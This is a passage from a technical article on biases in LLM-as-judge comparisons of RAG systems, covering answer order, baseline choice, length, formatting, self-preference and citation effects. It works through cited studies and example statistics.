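| Global, QMSum | Comprehensiveness | 59 / 0 | 29 | 6 / 0 | 3 |
| Global, QMSum | Diversity | 91 / 91 | 91 | 59 / 56 | 57 |
| Global, ODSum-story | Comprehensiveness | 26 / 6 | 16 | 12 / 3 | 8 |
| Global, ODSum-story | Diversity | 85 / 74 | 79 | 61 / 47 | 54 |

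The paper's main text and appendix label the two orders in opposite ways. These figures use the labels from the appendix, which describes GPT-4o as often strongly favouring the first summary. The choice of labels does not affect the averages.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the local version of GraphRAG won 97% of the comprehensiveness comparisons on QMSum when its answer came first and 12% when it came second. A builder who used only one order could have reported a large win for either system. Averaging the two orders gives 54%, which removes the bias but contains little information. All the QMSum percentages match fractions of 34, so the test probably used 34 queries. In that case, GPT-4o picked a different winner on at least 29 of them when the order was swapped.

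On average, coming first rather than second added about 16 points with GPT-5.4 and 29 with GPT-4o. On diversity, however, order had a larger effect with GPT-5.4 in all four comparisons. Its verdicts on the local version's diversity on QMSum (62% and 38%, averaging 50%) closely resemble the example of two equal systems.

The conclusion that vector RAG beats the global version on comprehensiveness held in all four tests, after the averaging and with both judges. Han and colleagues also conclude that the global version is more diverse. The evidence for this is strong with GPT-4o but weak with GPT-5.4, whose averages were 57% and 54%. Even its better result on QMSum, 20 wins in 34, has a p-value of about 0.39. The local version's lead on diversity disappeared when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

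The result on comprehensiveness is the opposite of what Edge and colleagues reported for GraphRAG. Position bias can't be the whole explanation, because vector RAG's advantage remains after averaging. Han and colleagues point to a difference in the questions. Most of theirs concern specific roles or events, while those in the GraphRAG evaluation were about a whole collection.

### Three ways to deal with order

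Counterbalancing means judging every pair in both orders and combining the two verdicts, either by averaging them or, more strictly, by declaring a winner only if they agree. An alternative that needs half as many judgments is to judge each pair once, in a random order.

Suppose a judge decides 70 of 100 questions on content, with 42 wins for the new system and 28 losses, and gives the other 30 to whichever answer comes first. The judge must always choose a winner. These are the expected results:

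| Method | Judgements | Wins–ties–losses | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system always first | 100 | 72–0–28 | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| Random order | 100 | 57–0–43 | 0.57 | 0.050 |
| Average of both orders | 200 | 42–30–28 | 0.57 | 0.041 |
| Both orders must agree, other pairs dropped | 200 | 42–0–28 | 0.60 | 0.059 |

Showing the answers in random order removes the bias on average, but it makes the verdicts random on the 30 questions where they depend on the order. Averaging both orders scores each of these questions as 0.5, which removes that noise and lowers the standard error. This improves precision as much as adding about 44% more questions would, but it takes twice as many judgements. If new questions took no effort to collect, it would be better to use 200 judgements on 200 questions in random order, for a standard error of 0.035. With only 100 questions, averaging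 both orders is better.

If the judge can't declare a tie, counting inconsistent pairs as ties gives the same win rate as averaging the verdicts from the two orders. Dropping those pairs raises the win rate to 0.60, because it then covers only the questions on which the judge was consistent. The evidence is no stronger, since the new system's lead is about 1.7 standard errors with or without the inconsistent pairs. Anyone who drops pairs should report how many, because winning 60% of 70 consistent pairs is a different claim from winning 60% of 100 questions.

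The methods differ more when the judge may declare ties. If the new system wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives it 0.75 and the strict rule gives it 0.5. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* also describes a lenient rule, which would count this as a win. Allowing ties can also make verdicts depend more on order. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models and explain its reasoning, all three verdicts stayed the same when the order changed for 301 instructions without ties, but for only 210 with ties allowed.

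The strict rule can discard many verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a different paper with the same main title as Shi and colleagues' study, applied the rule to 400 items with five judges. It turned 13% to 33% of each judge's verdicts into ties, but accuracy rose only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved significantly (p = 0.004, before correction for multiple tests), while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the most biased judges in Norman and colleagues' tests, so it had more room to improve.

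Xu and colleagues compared averaging with random order by counting how often a judge's preferences among three models contradicted one another. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced these contradictions by 17% to 44%. Part of this gain may come from extra judgements, because averaging used four per pair and random order used one. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the contradictions, because that judge followed position so often that averaging mostly produced near-ties, which easily led to contradictions.

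Averaging cancels the bias exactly only if the first place is worth the same number of points to both systems. This can't be true near the limits. If a system deserves a 95% win rate, a 15-point bonus can raise it only to 100%, while coming second lowers it to 80%, for an average of 90%. The direction is right, but the advantage looks smaller than it is. An analyst can instead estimate the effect of order as part of a statistical model, an approach that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to 1977. In its simplest form, the probability that A wins when it comes first is

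1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + d)),

where a and b are the strengths of the two systems and d is the advantage of coming first. When A comes second, d changes sign. If A wins 80% of the time in first place and 60% in second, the model estimates a win rate of 71% without the effect of order, and simple averaging gives 70%. The difference is usually this small for pairs of answers. It matters more when a judge rates many items in one prompt. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, show that shuffling the items and averaging the ratings can then give a biased comparison of two groups, however many ratings the researcher collects.

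### Changing the baseline

Builders often compare several systems with one baseline and rank them by win rate. This assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Win rates don't have to behave this way, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Take three RAG systems and 90 questions:

| Questions | Best answer | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 about single facts | A | B | C |
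| 30 about broad themes | B | C | A |
| 30 comparing documents | C | A | B |

Out of 90 questions, A beats B on 60, B beats C on 60, and C beats A on 60. If C is the baseline, A has a win rate of 33% and B has 67%, so B appears much better than A, even though A beats B on two thirds of the questions when the two are compared directly.

Xu and colleagues found a cycle among 20 language models answering the instructions in AlpacaEval, a general test set. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and one judgement per pair in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. When they averaged four judgements per pair, two in each order, no cycles remained among the 20 models, so the cycle was at least partly due to position bias and noise.

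Judges can also contradict themselves on a single question. In the four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 4% to 8% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. Most of these cases involved near-ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. Without a category for near-ties, the rate was below 3% for both judges.

Even without a cycle, a different baseline can change the ranking. GPT-4o had a win rate of 68% against both Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4-Turbo had 67% against Llama 3 70B and 72% against Claude 3 Opus. Compared directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo each had a win rate of 50%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. That figure somewhat exaggerates the baseline's effect, because closely matched models will sometimes change places by chance.

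A baseline that is much stronger or weaker than the systems under test can also make their ranking less accurate. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as baselines on 750 queries. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of them, and those queries gave almost no information about how the others compared. They then correlated each baseline's ranking with one built from all possible pairings, where 1 means the same order. The ranking based on o3 scored 0.82, the lowest, while the one based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, scored 0.96. A closed-book model that loses to every RAG system on most questions would be a poor baseline for the same reason.

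These results limit what readers can infer by comparing win rates from separate papers. TagRAG's reported win rate against LightRAG is higher than PathRAG's, but TagRAG might still lose to PathRAG in a direct comparison. The two evaluations also used different questions, judges and underlying models.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of systems and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts win rates from the differences in strength. On their 20 models, this raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%, after adjustment for answer length. Like Elo ratings, the fitted strengths always produce a single ranking, so a cycle would be visible only if the report also included the win rate for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary for two or three systems, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing directly.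 They also advise using a single baseline when there is a natural one, such as the version of a product already in use.

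## Experiments on answer length, style and authorship

Judging every pair in both orders cancels position bias because each answer appears once in each position. It can't cancel a preference for longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change their length. The same is true of preferences for headings, bullet points, citations or the writing habits of a particular model.

These biases are a particular problem in RAG comparisons because they tend to favour the same system on most questions. The system that retrieves more usually writes the longer answer, and it may add headings and references that a plain baseline lacks. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a judge decides 80 of 100 questions on content, split 40–40, and gives the other 20 to whichever answer is longer. If each system writes the longer answer on half of those 20, both win 50. If one system writes the longer answer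 on 18 of them, it wins 58, and adding more questions would not bring that share down.

### Planting a difference

An experimenter can measure such a bias by writing two answers that differ in only one respect and should otherwise tie. Sadman Kabir Soumik did this in *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study that also tested the strict rule for swapped verdicts. The 375 pairs were of five kinds:

| Tested feature | The two answers | Pairs |
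|---|---|---|
| Length | A short answer and an expansion meant to add no new facts (averages of 64 and 178 words) | 50 |
| Completeness | A full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length | 25 |
| Style | The same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type | 100, half in each order |
| Position | The same answer twice | 50 |
| Authorship | Answers to the same question by two different models | 150 |

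The bias score is the share of verdicts for the tested feature minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. A judge that chose Markdown 80% of the time and prose 20% would score 0.60. The completeness pairs are a control, because there the longer answer really is better. These are the results with a minimal prompt:

| Judge | Style score (positive favours Markdown) | Length score (positive favours longer) | Chose the complete answer |
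|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Four of the five judges strongly favoured Markdown. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, where Claude was neutral and GPT-4o favoured prose. Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the Gemini models favoured Markdown much more strongly than either GPT-4o or the two people did.

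The length scores differ in sign, but with 50 pairs the 95% margin can be as wide as ±0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash's for long ones could both be chance. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is less likely to be chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar split among reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. On school mathematics problems, one reward model was more accurate when the correct solution was the wordy one (83.7% against 49.5%), and another when it was the concise one (84.9% against 71.0%). A team therefore needs to test its own judge before assuming that length helps the new system.

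Soumik reports position scores of at most 0.04, which show that these judges seldom favor a position when the two answers are identical. The position pairs contained only identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, so the scores don't support Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible for real answers. On 400 pairs of different answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o called 4% ties in one order, and requiring agreement between both orders raised the share to 21%.

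### Which remedies worked

Soumik compared the minimal prompt with eight other strategies: swapping the answers, taking a majority vote over three runs, using a panel of different models, scoring with a rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, supplying a reference answer, and two combinations. The main analysis covers four of these with all five judges, giving 20 tests of whether a strategy brought a judge's verdicts closer to human ones on the MT-Bench pairs.

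Two improvements survived the Holm correction under both tests Soumik ran. Combining a rubric, reasoning and swapping raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, but this result survived the correction only in a regression (p = 0.0009) and not in McNemar's test (p = 0.004). McNemar's test uses only the items where exactly one of the two prompts matched the human label. The correction multiplies the third-smallest of 20 p-values by 18, giving about 0.02 for the regression and 0.07 for McNemar's test.

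Closer agreement with people did not always mean less bias. Reasoning reduced Claude's style score from 0.68 to 0.49, but the score was 0.73 with the combination that agreed best with people. Reasoning also raised GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to 0.26. The results were different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87%. Requiring the same verdict in both answer orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

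Soumik's more direct advice is to convert both answers to the same format before judging. This removes the formatting bias, but also any real benefit that readers get from a table or list. If formatting is part of the product, the team can judge the answers in both their original and converted formats and report how much the win rate changes.

### Why the size of a planted effect does not carry over

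Planting a difference between otherwise evenly matched answers can show that a feature changes verdicts, but not how many points it adds to a real win rate. If Llama never declared a tie, its length score of 0.44 would mean that it chose the longer answer 72% of the time, 22 points above even. If only a fifth of a team's questions produce answers as evenly matched as the planted ones, and content decides the rest, this bias adds only 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 points to a new system's win rate, even if that system's answers are always longer. The effect could also be larger than the planted one, because real answers may differ in length, headings and citations at once.

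The harm also depends on how often the answer with the favoured feature is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied models that judge answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised this share to 50%, the same judges did only slightly better than guessing.

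Faults in the planted answers can also distort the result. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), a model wrote wrong answers for judges to reject. A length limit intended for one-letter verdicts also applied to these answers and cut many of the Turkish ones to a few words. One judge, GLM, then chose the correct answer about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 questions but disappeared when Ballı fixed the setting. The fault had also changed the measured preference for Markdown, and in one case reversed it. Ballı found the problem only by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating any statistics.

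Soumik's pairs had a similar but milder fault. In 16 of the 50 length pairs, the answer meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so the published scores use actual length. Ballı also cites an earlier version of the study that reported style bias of 0.76 to 0.92. The published range, averaged over both answer orders, is 0.10 to 0.76.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

An analyst can also estimate the effect of length from real answers. The best-known method comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They modelled the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

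logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x],

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second, L_m and L_b are the lengths of the answers, s is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ is the effect of length on this judge's verdicts. The function tanh levels off, so going from 1,000 to 1,200 extra words matters less than going from 0 to 200. The third term allows for instructions that are unusually hard for the baseline. After fitting the model, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

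For a question of average difficulty, the third term is zero. If the strength difference is 0.2, φ is 0.5 and the new system's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.2 + 0.38), or 64%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is logistic(0.2), or 55%, so the estimated effect of length is nine percentage points.

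Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Preview was both a tested model and the baseline, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50% by definition. Asking for concise answers lowered its unadjusted win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. After adjustment, these win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the win rates' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (p = 0.07).

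The method is harder to apply to two RAG systems and 100 questions. AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of each instruction from more than 120 models, whose answers vary widely in length. If one RAG system always writes about 300 words more than the other, the length term is nearly the same on every question, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from a difference in quality. Splitting the questions by which answer is longer has the same problem, because one group may contain only a few questions.

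A more basic objection is that length can be part of quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information in an answer. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the longer version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with loosely related detail also lost, while answers written to a prompt asking for thorough coverage won, so the judge in these tests was not simply rewarding length. Soumik's results show that the amount of information isn't the whole explanation, because three of the five judges tended to favour expansions meant to contain no new facts.

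For RAG, the objection means that adjusting the win rate for length can remove part of the benefit of retrieval. If a system finds three relevant policies where the baseline finds one, its answer will be longer because it found more. Setting the length difference to zero treats that extra material as a distortion. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. The unadjusted win rate measures which system's answers the judge prefers as users would receive them, so a report should give both figures. Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, which avoids the regression but requires several baseline answers per question.

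### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference matters most when the two systems run on different models and the judge is related to one of them, as can happen when a team replaces the model behind its product. If both systems use the same model, the judge is equally related to both, so much of the bias should cancel. Some may remain, because an answer that quotes documents contains less of the model's own wording than a closed-book answer.

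A judge that often picks its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measure of self-preference, which subtracts the scores a judge gives other models from those it gives itself, does not account for this. The paper instead compares the judge's scores with "gold" judgements of quality, but these come from three other language models and may contain biases of their own.

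Questions with verifiable answers avoid that problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses them to divide a judge's net bias into two parts:

bias = (share of questions where its own answer is worse) × (rate at which it picks that answer anyway) − (share where its own answer is better) × (rate at which it rejects that answer).

Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 60 of 100 questions and worse on 40. It picks its own answer on 54 of the 60 and on 12 of the 40, for a total of 66. The net bias is only 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, because 6 undeserved losses offset half of the 12 undeserved wins. Even those 12 wins may not show self-preference, because a weak judge might choose the worse answer just as often when neither answer is its own.

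Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, included that comparison in a study of 20 models that all answered the same 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and two answers to a question counted as equal in quality if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. As a check, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be difficult.

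Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues calculated a self-preference score by taking the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times and subtracting the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, with rates of 74.1% and 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, with rates of 19.3% and 42.2%, so it tended to reject its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

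Seven of the 20 models were poor judges, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time when the quality gap was large. Among the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three were in between, so capable judges were not always neutral. Yang and colleagues then had four models choose a winner separately on each of five criteria and took the majority vote. This reduced the models' bias by an average of 31.5%, but most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat.

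Yang and colleagues' subtraction doesn't fully remove general preferences for length or style, although they argue that it does. Differences in length largely average out in the comparison pairs, which come from many models, but a judge's own answers may all be long. If LongCat-Flash-Chat writes long answers and prefers long answers regardless of who wrote them, it will have a positive score without any special preference for itself. Claude's negative score is similarly ambiguous, because GPT-5 and Gemini may have rated its answers too highly.

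### Judges related to the model that wrote the answer

Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge avoids much of this difficulty. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models, meaning models from the same developer and generation. A judge from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a related model. The table gives each family's average win rate in per cent:

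| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Simply comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would have been misleading, because the families' answers differed in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% and the other families' answers an average of 46%, but about half of that 16-point gap exists because Qwen's answers were stronger. The Yi judge looks neutral because it rated Yi's answers about the same as everyone else's, but the other judges rated Yi's answers much lower.

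Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts to their statistical model for 248 pairs on which two annotators agreed. The family effect barely changed, which suggests that related judges were not merely recognising better answers. Part of the effect seems to come from familiarity. Related models' text was easier for a judge to predict word by word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The judges were fairly weak, and their choice of winner changed in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so these figures may not apply to current models.

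Evidence on whether newer models favor their own family is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges each ranked eight answers to medical questions, and they put answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. The judges in *Re-Search* (2026) rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than other judges did, but every judge still ranked GPT-5.4 first. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own output. GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions an average score of 0.48, lower than the 0.58 Gemini 3.1 gave them.

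The average bias of 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval top ten, so it could decide a close comparison. The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to either system's model. Disguising which model wrote an answer is less dependable. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse that effect.

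### Answers in different languages

Familiarity might also explain why judges treat languages differently. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which indicates a preference for English answers. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

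Zhou and colleagues then measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. More predictable answers tended to do better, but the correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the judge still preferred English when two answers were equally predictable. This preference could affect a RAG comparison if one system answers in the language of the retrieved documents and the other in the language of the question. Translating both answers into the same language before judging would remove that difference, but translation errors could then affect the verdict.

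## Experiments on whether the judge checks answers against the sources

A judge unaffected by length, style or authorship can still choose the wrong answer if it doesn't check the facts. A retrieval-augmented answer can read well and cite its passages but still contradict them. The judge's ability to detect the contradiction depends first on what its prompt contains.

Suppose two systems answer a question about how Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league. The retrieved passages report a 48% increase. One answer gives that figure, while the other is longer and better organised but gives 35%.

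A judge that receives only the answers can compare their clarity and coverage and detect where they disagree, but it must rely on its own knowledge to decide which is right. With the retrieved passages, the judge can also find claims that the passages contradict or don't support, and check whether a refusal to answer was justified. It can't determine from the passages alone whether they are wrong or whether the search missed a better document. With a reference answer, the judge can detect disagreement with the reference, including errors that come from a bad passage. But a reference usually covers only the main points, so the judge can't use it to confirm additional details.

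Edge and colleagues gave their judge only the answers, while Infineon's judge also received passages. *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), a test of question answering on long financial documents, gave its judge a reference answer and only the relevant excerpts, because judging is easier when the judge doesn't have to read the whole document.

A team that gives the judge passages must also decide which ones. Checking each answer against the passages its own system retrieved shows whether the system was faithful to them, but an answer can pass this check and still be wrong because the system retrieved an outdated document.

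### Planting errors in the passages

*Eval-Pair Matrix* tested whether judges notice contradictions whose location the researchers know. It started with 300 questions from GaRAGe, a dataset with human-written answers and labelled source passages. For each question, a language model chose one claim that the answer depended on, replaced it with a plausible false one, and rewrote every passage that stated or implied the original claim. In the WNBA example, the model changed 48% to 35%.

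The replacement then had to pass five checks. It had to be the right kind of value, change the answer, appear consistently in all the rewritten passages, leave no trace of the original, and contradict the original passages. Of the 300 records, 275 passed.

GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions using only the altered passages. About half of their answers repeated the planted claim without also giving the true one. Many of the others avoided the planted claim or refused to answer. Grok refused 25% of the time and GPT 5%. The same three models then judged every answer, including their own, against the original passages. The judges were not told about the alterations but were instructed to flag any factual error.

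Recall is the share of answers with the planted claim that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged answers that contained the planted claim. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When Gemini judged GPT's answers, its precision was 89.2% and its recall 86.4%, for an F1 of 87.8%. Across the nine combinations of judge and answering model, F1 ranged from 79.7% to 87.9%. Recall ranged from 77.8% to 90.6%, so the judges missed between 9% and 22% of the answers with planted errors. They missed a third of those that mentioned both the true and the false value.

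The precision figures probably understate the judges' performance. A person reviewed 25 flagged answers that the automatic labels had marked as not containing the planted claim. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error, such as an accounting rule credited to the wrong regulator. Of the other three, two were mislabeled and one was unclear.

All three models judged each answer, so the study could compare judges on identical text. On average, a judge caught planted errors in its own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Gemini caught errors in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other judges did, but the difference was similar on GPT's and Grok's answers, so Gemini was the more sensitive judge overall. Averaging over the three models cancels such differences in sensitivity.

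Judges flagged answers without the planted claim 4.3 points less often when their own model had written them. *Eval-Pair Matrix* attributes this gap to the labels covering only the planted claim, while the judges' task covered any error. But the human review suggests that most of these flags are correct, so a judge that raises fewer of them on its own model's answers may be missing real errors. The study is therefore good evidence against a large self-preference effect for planted contradictions, but it doesn't rule out leniency towards other mistakes.

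It also doesn't show how much the passages helped, because every judge received them. A judge that had memorized the true attendance figure could have caught the error without the passages. The judges do seem to have used them, since at least 94% of the passages they cited for planted errors were ones the researchers had altered for the answering models.

### Choosing between two answers with the source in view

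Finding an error in one answer is a different task from choosing between two answers. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench to test the second task. It contains 2,000 pairs of answers, each with its source text, in five sets of questions and three of summaries. A fixed order of criteria determines the better answer:

1. Refusal: an answer should decline if the source lacks the necessary information, and only then.
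2. Faithfulness: if both answers attempt the question, the one whose claims the source supports wins.
3. Completeness: if both are equally faithful, the more thorough one wins.
4. Conciseness: if both are equally complete, the one with less unnecessary material wins.

Under this order, a thorough answer with an invented fact ranks below a less complete answer that the source supports. Some pairs came from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote a flawed version of an answer. For example, it removed material based on some passages and expanded the rest, so that the incomplete answer was about as long as the complete one.

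The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the better answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the scores, in per cent, of the best of the 20 models tested and two others:

| What distinguishes the answers | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, source contains the answer | 96.0 | 92.0 | 64.0 |
| Refusal, source lacks the answer | 48.4 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
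| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 41.2 | 39.6 |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 20.4 | 12.9 |
| All eight sets, including summaries | 55.3 | 51.9 | 45.8 |

OpenAI's o1 was good at recognising an unnecessary refusal, but it consistently chose a justified refusal over an invented answer on fewer than half of the pairs. With o1 as the judge, a RAG system that invents answers when its search fails could therefore beat one that reports finding nothing. On conciseness, all three models did worse than guessing. A preference for longer answers would explain this, since the concise answers to questions averaged 116 tokens and the others 281.

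Judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether six judges' explanations applied the right criterion. When correct verdicts counted only if they passed this check, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Telling judges exactly which criterion to use improved their accuracy only slightly, so the four-step order was not the main difficulty.

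These results are from early 2025, and the leading models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are now a better guide to which criteria are difficult than to current accuracy. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on part of the benchmark and found accuracy only slightly above chance. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its wording instead of asking the model for a verdict, so chance was 50% and their figures can't be compared with those in the table.

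Inconsistency can also limit stronger judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. A judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers on a quarter of pairs can't score above 75% under the ContextualJudgeBench rule, even if all its other verdicts are right.

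### Citations that sway the verdict

Citations make an answer look better supported, whether or not they support it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured this with 200 pairs of answers to questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Both answers in a pair had the same content, so the correct verdict was always a tie, but one also displayed source titles, citation markers or similar material. GPT-5.5 chose the version with the added material 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the effect, and source titles alone were among the strongest triggers.

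The same display of citations rarely led the judges to choose a clearly wrong answer. When only one answer was correct, the three judges chose it at least 93% of the time. Citations therefore affect the judges' choices most when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when a team compares two versions of one system.

Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the bias, but it could also stop them from recognising a real difference between answers. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the plain one gave the full chain of evidence and the one with citations left out or weakened a step. Two annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 pairs. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the plain answer only 71.5% of the time and declared a tie on the rest. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

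Zhao and colleagues had more success with two calls to the model. The first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, and the second compared the records. The three judges then chose the better answer at least 97% of the time, at more than five times the cost. However, the first call does part of the judging because it already identifies missing support.

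*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The human judges could open the cited sources, but the four language models saw only the answers. After adjustment for length and content, an increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. More citations overall lowered it by 3.5 points with people, while the effect on the models ranged from negligible to a loss of 12.8 points. The models therefore seem to reward a variety of sources that they cannot check, although they don't simply favour answers with more citations.

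An arbitrary label can change a judge's verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o tended to prefer an answer labelled 2025 over one labelled 1950, and it was also more likely to prefer an answer labelled as an expert's. If only one of two systems prints dates and source names, part of its win rate may come from those labels.

### When the judge's knowledge conflicts with the documents

Retrieved documents may contradict what the judge learnt in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. The judge had to decide whether an answer matched the reference it received, whether or not that reference was true.

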